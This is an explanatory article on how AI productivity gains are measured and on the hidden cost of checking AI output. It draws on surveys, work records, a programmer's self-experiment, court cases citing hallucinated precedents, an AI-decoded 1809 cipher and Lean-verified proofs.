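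The estimates are rough. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also had to guess from timestamps when people did the work, so an engineer who worked on something for a week but recorded it all on Friday would seem to have done it all that day. And because the repository doesn't show how many hours anyone worked, these figures can't be converted into time saved. Epoch AI treats them as an upper bound.

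### Work people do only because they have AI

Both analyses estimate how long people would have taken to do the same work by hand, but without AI they might not have done it at all. When AI makes some tasks quicker, people do more of them, including tasks that weren't worth doing before, which METR (2026) calls task substitution. Deng found that three and a half of one colleague's eight pull requests were work of this kind and made up 47 percent of the estimated time without AI. If that extra work had no value, a factor of 10 for this person would fall to 5.3.

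To illustrate the problem, METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day and produces four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour by hand. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each type of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

| Work to be done | Time without AI | Time with AI | Gain in speed |
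| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old workload: 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 8 hours | 6 hours | 33% |
| New workload: 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 12 hours | 8 hours | 50% |

The increase in the value of the engineer's work lies between these two figures. The figure based on the old workload is too low because it leaves out the benefit of doing more of the work that now takes less time. The figure based on the new workload is too high because the engineer never considered the extra four pull requests worth four hours. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises by 41 percent.

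The gap between the figures grows as AI improves. If a pull request took five hours by hand and takes one with AI, the gain is 67 percent on the old workload and 200 percent on the new one, while value rises by 124 percent. Transcripts and repositories record the new workload, so they tend to overstate the benefit. An experiment on a fixed list of tasks that people would have done anyway tends to understate it.

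*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the model behind these comparisons, in which people divide their time among tasks to get the most value. They can do this only if they know where AI helps. Someone who uses AI where it slows them down, as many people did on short chores, may spend more time on the wrong tasks, and the true gain could then lie outside METR's range.

METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less than the time it would take by hand. For these tasks, comparing delegation with *H* overstates the gain. If a chart would take five hours by hand and takes 30 minutes with AI, but is only worth 40 minutes of the person's time, the gain is 10 minutes, not four and a half hours. It can easily become a loss if prompting and checking take longer than expected. Examples from METR's staff include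 building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. The second may well be worth doing if it catches an error.

Counts of code have the same problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. In a METR note, Thomas Kwa uses a standard economic formula to calculate that if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their overall research output would rise by a factor of 8 to the power of one half, or about 2.8.

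But AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's first experiment, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Kwa takes a central value of 1.83, which reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up routine code more than important code, research output rises by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's best guess for the increase in research output is about 2.5-fold, though others at METR disagree.

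*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) finds a similar pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It uses records of when developers used AI to compare those who had started with similar ones who hadn't. Together, autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180 percent, but the number of projects by only 50 percent. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage didn't rise. The paper's explanation is that people are still a bottleneck in the later stages of production. Checking is probably part of that bottleneck, but these totals can't show how much of the gap comes from checking rather than from other release work or a lack of demand for more apps.

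### Do experienced programmers gain more?

Researchers can also use work records to compare people with different amounts of experience. A much-cited example is *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), which studies GitHub code. The paper changed considerably before *Science* published it in 2026.

The researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code because the programmers didn't say whether they had used AI. They took functions (small, self-contained pieces of a program) that people had written, had one AI model describe each in English, and had another write a new function from the description. They taught the classifier to tell the two versions apart, then applied it to more than 30 million commits that 160,097 programmers made from 2019 to 2024. By the end of that period, it classified 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States as AI-written.

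Daniotti and colleagues (2026) then compared each American programmer's output in quarters when they used more AI and quarters when they used less. In the final version of the paper, going from no AI-written code to 29 percent was associated with a 3.6 percent increase in commits. Senior programmers accounted for all of it, with an increase of 6.2 percent. Early-career programmers had no statistically significant gain, even though the newest GitHub users had AI write 37 percent of their code, compared with 27 percent for the most experienced.

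The 2025 version put the overall increase at 2.4 percent and didn't report separate gains by experience. It suggested that AI might narrow the gap between junior and senior programmers because beginners used AI more, but the final version warns that AI may widen the gap.

Daniotti and colleagues suggest that seniors get more out of AI because they interpret its code and spot mistakes faster. That would support the claim that checking AI's work takes expertise, but they didn't measure mistakes or code quality. The number of commits is a poor substitute, because a beginner who struggles with a feature may commit twenty small changes, while one who gets it from AI may commit a single large one. AI could therefore help beginners without increasing their commits.

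Experience is measured by how long someone has been active on GitHub, so a programmer with 20 years in the profession and a new account counts as a beginner. It is also hard to tell cause from effect. Starting a new project, for example, may lead a programmer both to use more AI and to make more commits that quarter. The 2025 version tested for some problems of this kind on data from the years before AI coding tools existed. Any "AI code" the classifier found in those years was a false alarm, and these false alarms didn't predict output. But that test can't rule out that busy programmers used the tools more once they existed. Classifier errors, on the other hand, probably make the estimated gains too small.

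The data end in 2024, before agents became common. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied the early effects of the agent in the code editor Cursor. According to a summary by Plushcap, organisations merged 39 percent more pull requests after the agent became available. Developers' acceptance rate for the agent's code was also 6 percent higher for each standard deviation of experience.

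Sarkar's measures are more direct than those from GitHub because they include people's messages to the agent and whether they accepted its code. But Sarkar measures skill only by work experience, which doesn't show how well someone knows a particular project or how many errors they notice.

Experienced developers' higher acceptance rate could mean that they get more correct code by giving better instructions, or that they let more errors through by trusting the agent too much. Some evidence favours the first explanation. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to plan with the agent before it wrote any code for each additional standard deviation of experience, and that people who planned first accepted more of its code. But this doesn't show that the code they accepted was correct.

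Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring skill at the task itself. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the person's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which rules a script must follow and notice when the script mishandles the end of the month.

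Claude also judged whether each session succeeded. A "verified" success needed hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. The figures below compare sessions from the same month that involved the same kind of work and had the same estimated value.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
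| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | up to 15% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement was between novices and people in the middle of the scale, who did almost as well as experts. Being a programmer mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34 percent for people in software jobs and 29 percent for people in other jobs. This suggests that someone can direct and check an agent's program without being able to write it, as long as they understand what it should do.

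However, Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. It treated people as more expert if they gave precise instructions, asked for specific checks, and corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. Someone who asks for tests therefore looks more expert and is also more likely to get the passing tests that count as verified success. This overlap may explain part of the gap between 15 and 30 percent.

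Unnoticed errors could distort the comparison in the other direction. If a novice thanks Claude for a wrong answer, the session may count as a verified success because the user explicitly confirmed the result. If novices do this more often than experts, the true gap is larger than the one in the table.

Sessions where something visibly went wrong are the best evidence here about repair, because the person had to deal with the problem. Novices were about three times as likely as others to give up without any code. Giving up wastes the time spent prompting, but it does less damage than accepting a program that doesn't work.

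## What workers report in surveys

Work records rarely show how long a task would have taken without AI, so researchers also ask workers to estimate it. Surveys can also cover work that logs don't record, such as an hour spent making sense of a colleague's AI-written memo. But workers may misremember or misjudge these things, and several of the best-known surveys come from companies that sell a remedy for the problem their survey describes.

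### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly academics, software engineers and researchers. Half regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were 1.4 to 2 times.

The range comes from three versions of the value question. The first was how many months the person would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The second was how many copies of that person, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The third was what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the third, but the two sets of answers didn't match well, so people evidently find it hard to estimate how much value AI adds.

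Gains in speed and value can differ because of task substitution, the extra work people take on when AI makes it quick. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. In a 40-hour week, that person does 36 hours of ordinary work plus a website that would have taken 120 hours, and can truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast. If hardly anyone needs the website, the week's work is no more valuable than before. Value can also rise more than speed, when AI makes possible an important project that nobody could have done by hand. METR expected a larger gap between the two measures than it found.

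### Why METR suspects overstatement

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They know that the programmers in METR's first experiment overestimated AI's effect, which may have made their answers more realistic, or too cautious. AI may also help less with their work, or they may have less freedom to switch to tasks where it helps more. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

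METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them, and is confident that both overstated their gains. It doubted two others because their descriptions didn't fit what agents can do. One person probably did have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thinks the gain was more in quantity than in value. The other two gave too little information to judge.

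Respondents also estimated their gains at other dates, with medians of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2.5 times for March 2027. They may really have gained by early 2025, but their estimate resembles the forecast that a different group, the programmers in METR's first experiment, made around that time. Those programmers expected to need 24 percent less time, which means working 1.3 times as fast, but they turned out to be slower.

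The sample may also favour enthusiasts. METR found participants through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's professional networks, and only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded.

The median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of large gains, partly because employers receive most of the benefit of faster work.

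### Danish workers and their pay records

A much larger Danish survey found far smaller savings. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) studied 11 occupations in which chatbots should be useful, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers. They invited 115,000 people through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. In the latest round, in late 2024, about 25,000 people from 7,000 workplaces completed the survey.

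Chatbot users estimated that they saved an average of 25 minutes on days they used a chatbot, but the typical user used one only every third or fourth day. Across all users, the saving averaged 2.8 percent of working time, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. It ranged from 6.8 percent for marketing staff whose employers encouraged chatbots to 0.6 percent for teachers whose schools didn't.

Humlum and Vestergaard linked the survey answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared how these changed for users and non-users after the release of ChatGPT and found no effect on average earnings or hours, with a margin of error that ruled out effects above 1 percent. Their March 2026 revision, retitled *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, follows the records to December 2024 and rules out average effects above 2 percent.

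We can't tell from these records whether the reported time savings are real. Someone who finishes a report early usually starts the next task instead of going home, and 85 percent of users said they put saved time into other tasks. Their recorded hours would be the same whether AI had saved them an hour a week or nothing.

In the 2026 version, about 8 percent of users whose employers had done nothing to promote chatbots reported taking on entirely new tasks because of them. The share rose to 17 or 18 percent where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them or trained people to use them. About 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks involved quality review, ethics or compliance, such as detecting AI-written homework. Chatbots also created new work for 4 percent of people who had never used one, including a tenth of the teachers in that group. The 2.8 percent figure covers only users, so it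 leaves out any time that non-users lost.

A 2.8 percent time saving makes a person about 1.03 times as fast, far below METR's 3 times. Occupation explains only a little of the difference, because Danish software developers whose employers encouraged chatbots still saved only about 7 percent. The tools, especially agents, had improved a great deal by early 2026. METR's respondents were also unusually experienced with AI, and their answers about speed could include work they would never have done by hand. The surveys don't show how much each of these factors contributes to the difference.

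### Hours spent supervising AI

Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) reports that AI saves workers about 11 hours a week, but that they spend 6.4 hours a week "botsitting", or supervising it. The 6.4-hour figure is the most widely quoted one on supervising AI. It comes from a survey of 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. Glean, which sells AI assistants and agents that draw on a company's internal data, conducted the survey in December 2025 and January 2026.

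Besides checking, botsitting includes giving the AI context, supervising it, debugging, cleaning up its output and switching between tools. The published total doesn't separate formulating tasks, checking results and repairing them. The survey suggests that failed attempts are common, since 60 percent of users said they rerun the same prompt in several tools because the first result wasn't good enough.

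Subtracting the 6.4 hours of botsitting from the 11 hours saved gives the correct net saving, 4.6 hours, only if workers ignored the botsitting when they estimated their savings. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* depends on the same assumption when it states that more than half of the saved time "comes back in another form". If workers had already allowed for the botsitting, subtracting it counts it twice, and the net saving is still 11 hours. People in timed experiments underestimated how long working with AI takes, so the workers surveyed may have allowed for some of the botsitting but not all.

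The 6.4 hours make up 37 percent of the time Glean's respondents reported spending with AI, which implies a total of about 17 hours a week. Danish chatbot users in late 2024 spent 2.2 percent of their working time with chatbots, or less than an hour a week. AI use grew quickly between the two surveys, but probably not twentyfold among comparable workers. Glean's respondents may have counted time spent in any program with AI features.

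Glean blames much of the wasted effort on AI tools that lack context about the company, a problem its product is meant to solve. Among workers whose tools lacked this context, 35 percent cleaned up AI output at least weekly, compared with 24 percent of the others. Better context may well help, since missing instructions cause many failures. But companies that connect AI to their internal data probably also give more training and have better-organised files, which may explain part of the difference.

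The title of Cawley's (2026) October TechRadar article, *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work*, overstates Glean's findings. Glean's respondents spent slightly more of their AI time on botsitting (37 percent) than on using AI to do their work (36 percent), but the 6.4 hours they spent botsitting is only about a sixth of a 40-hour week.

Some of the saved time may go to extra work, according to a poll from the same month. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) reports on 1,068 American workers surveyed for Hubstaff, which sells software for tracking employees' time. Among those who used AI, 46 percent said their employer expected more work from them after they started using it, and 26 percent said they put saved time into extra tasks. Workers under that pressure may have less time to check results.

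### How many people check

Survey results seem to conflict on whether people check AI output. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults for Google, which sells AI products, and the Ad Council's research institute. About three-quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they checked at least some of the time, for example by comparing the result with other online sources. But *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66 percent of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it.

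The same worker can report both checking AI output and using it unchecked, for instance if they check an important contract but send a routine email unread. Neither answer shows how thorough the checks are or how many errors they catch, and skipping a check on a trivial email may be sensible.

### Knowing when to stop checking

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, explains why checking can be tiring in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article for The Conversation. People generally know when something they wrote themselves is good enough, but people checking a text can't easily tell when to stop, because they don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. Feigh calls the effort of checking the verification burden, and links the term to a paper in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Information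 Systems.

A small calculation shows why it is hard to know when to stop checking an AI's report. Suppose the report has a 20 percent chance of containing an error, which an expert would notice half the time on each reading and a novice 5 percent of the time. The table shows the chance that the report still contains an error after an expert or a novice has read it several times and found nothing.

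| Readings that found nothing | Expert | Novice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 19% |
| 2 | 6% | 18% |
| 3 | 3% | 18% |

Suppose also that each reading takes 5 minutes and an unnoticed error wastes 2 hours. The expert's first reading saves 12 minutes on average, because it has a 10 percent chance of preventing a 2-hour loss. The second saves about 7 minutes and the third less than 4, so the expert should stop after two. The novice's first reading saves only about a minute, so it isn't worth doing. If an error would waste 20 hours instead, the expert should stop after five readings. The novice should read the report 20 times and would still face an 8 percent chance of an error.

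In practice, repeated readings help less than this, because someone who has overlooked an error once will probably overlook it again. People also don't know how likely an error is or how much time it would waste. If the chance of an error were 5 percent and an error wasted only 2 hours, the expert could skip checking. Finding no errors reassures a novice as much as it does an expert, but a novice's failure to find any is almost no evidence that the report is correct.

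Feigh describes two other burdens. One is time, because finding an error starts a new round of correcting and rechecking. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix an error they had found if fixing it took more work. The other is motivation, because writing produces visible progress, while an hour of checking may only confirm that nothing was wrong. This may be one way automation bias sets in. Airport screeners similarly miss rare threats more often than common ones.

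People who check AI's work may also know it less well than if they had done it themselves. Feigh cites an analysis of 86 studies, which found that people remember what they produced much better than what they only read.

This account explains why checking may be tiring, but it doesn't establish that people who use AI are more tired overall. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), a report for the polling company Gallup, found that most people who use AI frequently noticed no change in mental effort, though they spent less time searching and writing. Perhaps effort that used to go into writing now goes into checking, or perhaps many people don't check enough to get tired. Feigh doesn't claim that checking always cancels out the benefit of AI, and suggests measuring whether people and AI together produce trustworthy work at a lower total cost.

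### Workslop and the people who receive it

Most of the answers so far have come from people who use AI themselves, but the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab asked workers about the AI-made work they receive. They call such work "workslop" when it looks good but lacks substance, such as a long report that never reaches a conclusion. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports that 40 percent of 1,150 American desk workers had received some in the past month, and that each case took about two hours to deal with. The survey ran in August and September 2025, and Harvard Business Review published the original article that September.

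BetterUp sells coaching and training to employers. Its infographic on workslop describes the problem as one of leadership and advertises BetterUp's platform as the solution. BetterUp's chief executive co-wrote a follow-up article, *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Harvard Business Review, 2026).

Going by BetterUp's figures, workslop appears to cost a company about $75 a month per employee, averaged over all employees, or an hour and a half of work at $50 an hour. BetterUp reports a cost of $186 per employee per month and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000, but $186 a month for all 10,000 would come to $22 million a year. The $9 million figure makes sense if the $186 applies only to the 40 percent who receive workslop.

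Even this may overstate AI's harm. Respondents had to guess whether AI had produced the work, and Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out that employees wrote poor memos and slides long before AI. If a colleague would otherwise have sent an equally bad memo, AI didn't cause the lost time. On the other hand, recipients don't notice every error, so their answers leave some out. Coacci (2025) reports that respondents classed 15 percent of the content they received at work as workslop, so the problem seems to be common even if the harm per person is modest.

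### How a colleague's lost time disappears

Suppose an employee would need an hour to write a project summary. They use AI to write it in 20 minutes instead, and send it to three colleagues without checking it. Each colleague spends 15 minutes working out what it means and correcting it. The employee has saved 40 minutes, but the colleagues have lost 45 in total, so the team is 5 minutes worse off.

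An employee who is asked in a survey how much time AI saved will honestly answer 40 minutes. Colleagues who don't use AI may not be asked, and those who do will probably think about their own tasks, not the summary. The total then shows a saving even though the team lost time. A survey about workslop has the opposite fault, because it records the 45 minutes lost but not the 40 saved.

If the employee had spent ten minutes checking, the colleagues might have been spared most of their 45 minutes, but the first survey would then have recorded a saving of only 30 minutes.

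*AI Debt*, a preprint, calls these hidden burdens "rework externalities" and argues for measuring the whole workflow instead of one user's savings. Southern (2026), in *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*, reports that Tobi Lütke, who runs the online retail platform Shopify, has complained about unreviewed AI output being passed to coworkers. The burden can also fall on people outside the company. Health care providers told the workslop researchers that some patients send them long AI-written diagnoses based on fitness tracker data.

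### What people can report accurately

People can be accurate about things they have seen for themselves. Danish workers overwhelmingly said that chatbots hadn't changed their earnings, and pay records showed the same. Workers' answers about how often they use AI, whether they have new tasks and whether they had to redo a colleague's work are probably fairly reliable for the same reason.

Workers' estimates of time saved are much less reliable, as the timed experiments showed. A worker's claim that AI saves them 10 or 20 percent of their time is therefore weak evidence that it saves any.

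Larger reported speedups are harder to dismiss entirely. Working 3 times as fast means taking 67 percent less time. If METR's respondents were off by about 40 percentage points, as the programmers in 2025 were, they would still take 27 percent less time, or work about 1.4 times as fast. Their error could be larger or smaller, and some of the time saved may be on work of little value. But the error would have to be much larger than the one METR measured for the median respondent to have gained no speed.

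Comparisons within a survey can also be more reliable than the totals. If everyone overestimates by the same proportion, Danish marketing staff still save about 11 times as much time as teachers. But enthusiastic users may overestimate more than others, which would exaggerate such differences.

METR recommends that AI companies ask managers and productivity researchers how much more valuable employees' work has become, since they may judge it with less bias. However, a manager who sees that a report arrived early may not know who spent the afternoon fixing it. METR also suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month, so that its salary question is no longer hypothetical.

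## Individual cases of checking and failing to check

Individual cases can show that something happens, and often how, but not how frequently, because most of the cases people hear about went badly or surprisingly well. For example, when a lawyer finds an invented precedent in a draft and deletes it, the error never appears in a court record.

### One programmer's log of 52 small tasks

One programmer ran a small randomized experiment on themselves to test whether an AI agent saved them time. *Agentic coding* (2026) reports the results for 52 tasks between October 2025 and March 2026. Before each task, the programmer estimated how long it would take by hand, then flipped a virtual coin to decide whether to do it by hand or describe it to the agent. When working by hand, they could still ask a chatbot a few simple questions, such as how to join two lists.

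Each ratio in the log is the time a task took divided by the estimated time, so a ratio of 1.5 means the task took 50 percent longer than estimated.

| Average ratio | With the agent (27 tasks) | By hand (25 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric mean | 1.34 | 1.08 |
| Median | 1.53 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.68 | 1.35 |

The programmer prefers the geometric mean, in which a task that takes twice as long as predicted cancels out one that takes half as long. By that measure, tasks took 34 percent longer than predicted with the agent and 8 percent longer by hand. The page's overview gives 1 percent for tasks done by hand. That figure may be left over from an earlier version, since the programmer posted the page on 11 March and the data run to 23 March. Going by the table, tasks took about 24 percent longer with the agent than by hand.

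According to the title, the agent had no effect on speed, but according to the summary, it made the programmer slower. The data are compatible with both. Individual ratios varied so much, from 0.3 to 4.8, that the gap of 0.33 between the arithmetic means has a margin of error of almost ±0.6. Reliably detecting a gap of 0.33 would take around 320 tasks, or nearly three years at this programmer's pace. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast, cheap model that was already well behind the best ones when the log began.

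The design is better than that of most personal reports. Because of the coin flip, the programmer couldn't give the agent only the tasks that suited it, and the estimates came first, so the method couldn't influence them. But the programmer knew which method they were using and may have tried harder with the one they preferred. They also chose which tasks to log and timed the work themselves.

The log is probably most useful for its account of where the time went. The programmer reviewed everything the agent wrote and often reworked large parts of it, which takes a lot of time relative to a small task. They also wonder whether the agent saves mental energy, but didn't measure that. Anyone can keep a similar log, and it would be a better guide to how much time they save than somebody else's.

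### Court filings that cite invented cases

The best-documented failures to check AI output are court filings that cite decisions an AI made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public list of them, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He says it covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was suspected but not confirmed. The list had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

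Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American cases, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' cases numbered 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to the time of the count.

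This split doesn't show which group checks more carefully, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents each group files. People representing themselves account for 60 percent of the cases. If they also filed 60 percent of the AI-assisted documents, their failure rate would equal the lawyers', but if they filed only a third, it would be about three times as high.

The total number of AI-assisted filings is probably very large. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports on Stanford research that examined civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed this year in two California counties and found signs of AI use in more than a third. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

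The number of new cases has also been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin adds more decisions from recent months. Invented cases are the easiest legal errors to detect, so other errors could be growing more common without appearing in the list. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. A citator, a service that tracks whether a decision is still good law, catches reliance on such decisions, but recognizing an unnecessary concession takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

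### Lawyers who could have checked

Finding out whether a case exists takes no legal training. The Free Law Project, where Hicks works, runs a free website where anyone can enter a citation and see the case. People without a lawyer may not know about the site, or that AI invents cases. Lawyers have fewer excuses, especially since *Mata v. Avianca* made the problem famous in 2023.

Two New York lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and filed what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that the lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and fined them and their firm $5,000.

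Similar failures continued after that warning. A senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court in England, apparently after reading an AI answer in an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies in which a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. The case is one of at least 25 affected by AI problems in England and Wales this year. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who, after learning that he had cited a made-up precedent, promised in a filing that it wouldn't happen again and then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

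Specialist legal research tools that look up real documents before answering also produce false material, at rates of 17 to 33 percent in a 2025 study cited by UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Some lawyers may nevertheless assume that these tools have already done the checking.

Other lawyers found out about an error and still didn't repair it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes one who led his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had a policy on using AI and had trained over 200 staff. When he learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist, he deleted only the quotation marks, so the filing still misrepresented what the cases said. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. In an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims based on them, and the judge called it a coverup. A Colorado lawyer discovered the problem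 before a hearing, said nothing to the court, and later falsely blamed an intern.

These lawyers had the skill to check their work, so the expertise claim is wrong if it means that being able to check is enough. The cases don't show how many lawyers check properly, since those who do rarely appear in Charlotin's list.

Weak incentives may explain some of the failures to check, as they do in Huang and colleagues' model. Vaquill found dollar amounts for 158 of the American lawyers' cases, with a median of $3,000. If looking up every case in a brief takes an hour worth $300, the median payment alone justifies the check only if skipping it carries more than a 10 percent chance of having to pay. Lawyers also risk their reputation and sometimes their licence, but much of the damage falls on clients, opponents and judges.

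Researchers have the same problem with references, although they can usually look one up in a minute. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 were invented in 2025 alone. Journals and the websites that host early versions of papers caught only a fraction of them. Invented references were especially common in papers by small teams and early-career researchers. These researchers may be less skilled at checking, but they may also use AI more or have fewer co-authors to notice a mistake.

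### A decoded letter

In other cases, people with little expertise could confirm an AI's result without redoing the work. In 1809, on Napoleon's orders, his stepson Eugène's headquarters sent General Marmont a coded letter about the positions of French and allied troops. No one had published a full solution until Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an image of the letter and a single prompt. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* reports that the model produced a solution in six hours. Church had to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), so he was a novice at this task.

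Church argues that the solution is "mechanically testable", because a wrong key would almost certainly not produce coherent text that fits the history. This is convincing as long as somebody applies the key. An AI can write a fluent letter about troop movements whether or not it has broken the code, so a coherent letter by itself proves little. The evidence is that one key, a fixed list that gives each sign the same meaning throughout, makes the whole letter coherent, and a short program can apply that key.

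The message also has to be long enough. In this kind of cipher, several signs can stand for the same letter, which allows more false solutions. Claude Shannon's theory of secrecy gives a rough minimum length. Choosing one of 26 letters for a sign takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits of information. Ordinary English is predictable enough that each letter of text rules out about 3.2 bits' worth of wrong keys, and French is similar. A false solution therefore becomes unlikely once the message has more than 4.7/3.2, or about 1.5, times as many letters as different signs.

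Astra had to decide which of 175 hand-drawn marks were the same sign, according to Ammon News' *AI decodes 217-year-old Napoleonic letter in 6 hours* (2026). Even if all 175 were different, about 260 letters would be enough to determine the solution, and the message fills two dozen lines. More letters would be needed if some signs stood for whole words.

The text also fits an order of 16 March 1809, in which Napoleon told Eugène to send Marmont, in cipher, the positions of the main forces. This match is weaker evidence because the AI consulted historical records while it worked, and they may have indicated what the letter was supposed to contain.

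Coherence is better evidence for the solution as a whole than for each detail. The decoded letter puts one army at eighty thousand men. If that number depended on a sign that appeared nowhere else, "sixty thousand" would make just as much sense. A historian who wanted to cite the figure would have to check how often the relevant signs occur. Church spent some evenings going over the result, then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it. This was a lot of checking for a six-hour job, but solving the cipher without digital tools could have taken weeks.

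Factoring is a clear example of a task whose result is much easier to check than to produce. An RSA number, of the kind used in encryption, is the product of two large primes. Finding the primes can take an enormous amount of computing, but anyone who has them can confirm the answer with one multiplication. For a small number such as 8,633, finding the factors takes some searching, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes very little effort. A single wrong digit in either factor would change the product. An expert is still needed to judge how much computing the factoring took and which encryption keys are now unsafe, because the multiplication doesn't show either.

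### Proofs that a computer has checked

Most mathematical proofs have no such shortcut, so a reader has to follow the argument. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer check the argument instead. Someone writes the definitions, theorem and proof in Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows by the rules of logic.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Roughly, it states that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment the focusing is much milder. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and the new proof covers every dimension. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a version in the proof assistant Lean the next day, and published both. Human referees often take months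 to check a long proof.

AI can also safely write the Lean proof, because Lean's check rejects any step that doesn't follow, whoever wrote it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an earlier set of results for which the model that found the proofs also translated them into Lean.

Lean can't confirm that a theorem means what its author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at zero, and subtraction on them stops there, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who used these numbers for a company's accounts could prove that income minus costs is never negative. Lean would accept the proof because the statement is true of those numbers, even though real companies can lose money.

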